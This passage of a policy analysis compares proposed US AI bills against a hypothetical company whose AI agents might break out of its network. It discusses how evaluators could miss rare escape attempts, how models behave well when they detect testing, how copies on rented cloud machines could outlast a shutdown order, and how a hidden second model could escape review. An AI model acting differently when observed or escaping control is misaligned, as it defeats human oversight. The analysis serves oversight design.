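| What officials would need from others | Chip sales records, to find developers that understate their work | Cloud providers, hosts and app stores that refuse unapproved models | Compute records, to check limits on what goes into training |

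The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte in July, tied its coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte). Whether such a rule would cover the company in the example depends on the minimum lawmakers set. The company's spending of $700 million a year might be enough, but officials would have to rely on its accounts. They could check these against chip sales, since a company that claims to do little AI research would have trouble explaining why it had 20,000 H100s.

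Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval to release the model. Its staff could apparently use the model without approval, so this requirement would not prevent either of the two attacks. If the company released the model without approval, the government could fine it, but the government would need cloud providers and app stores to cut off access quickly.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the example, because evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff used it. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Although the bill regulates developers directly, a limit on inputs would be an indirect rule. Because the company owns its chips, officials would have to rely mostly on the company's own figures for compute. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect let CAISI ban fully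 automated AI research.

The sponsors describe the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could exceed, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says it would include civil penalties. Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer could produce the model in the example with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for less than $5 million.

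Emergency orders also need someone to carry them out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could work while the model runs on the company's own servers and the company cooperates. If agents had copied the model to rented machines elsewhere, the cloud providers would have to find those machines and switch them off. They could do this much faster if the law already required them to keep records and have someone on call to receive the order.

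Anthropic has circulated its own weaker bill. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the model in the example, but *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the bill would take effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. An attack on one hospital might not qualify, even if a test had clearly predicted it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is today.

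### What an evaluation can miss

An approval system depends on the quality of its evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one such proposal, warns that a requirement for approval has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. If developers could choose and pay private verifiers, a strict verifier might lose customers.

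Good evaluators can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose the agents in the example try to break out of the company's network once in every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who watches 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. If the company's staff give the agents a million tasks a day, there will be about ten attempts a day. Evaluators can improve their chances by choosing situations that tempt the agents to break out, but they have to guess which situations those are.

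The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the evaluators leave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models could already distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This would be less of a problem if evaluators could watch the model during real work, as the SAFE AI Act's embedded staff might.

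Testing one copy of a model may not reveal what a thousand copies do together. The company can also change the model after the test by connecting it to new tools, letting it reason for longer or training it further. A law would have to specify which changes require a new test. Evaluators could not keep up if every small update required one, but without any retesting, a company could get approval for a weak version and improve it afterwards.

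Evaluators also can't test a model they don't know exists. In a year, the company's 20,000 chips could do about five times as much computing as was needed to train the model in the example. The company might have used the rest for experiments and everyday work, or to train a second model that it never showed the evaluators. Officials could identify the spare capacity from chip sales records, but they would have to inspect the data centre's logs to find out how the company used it.
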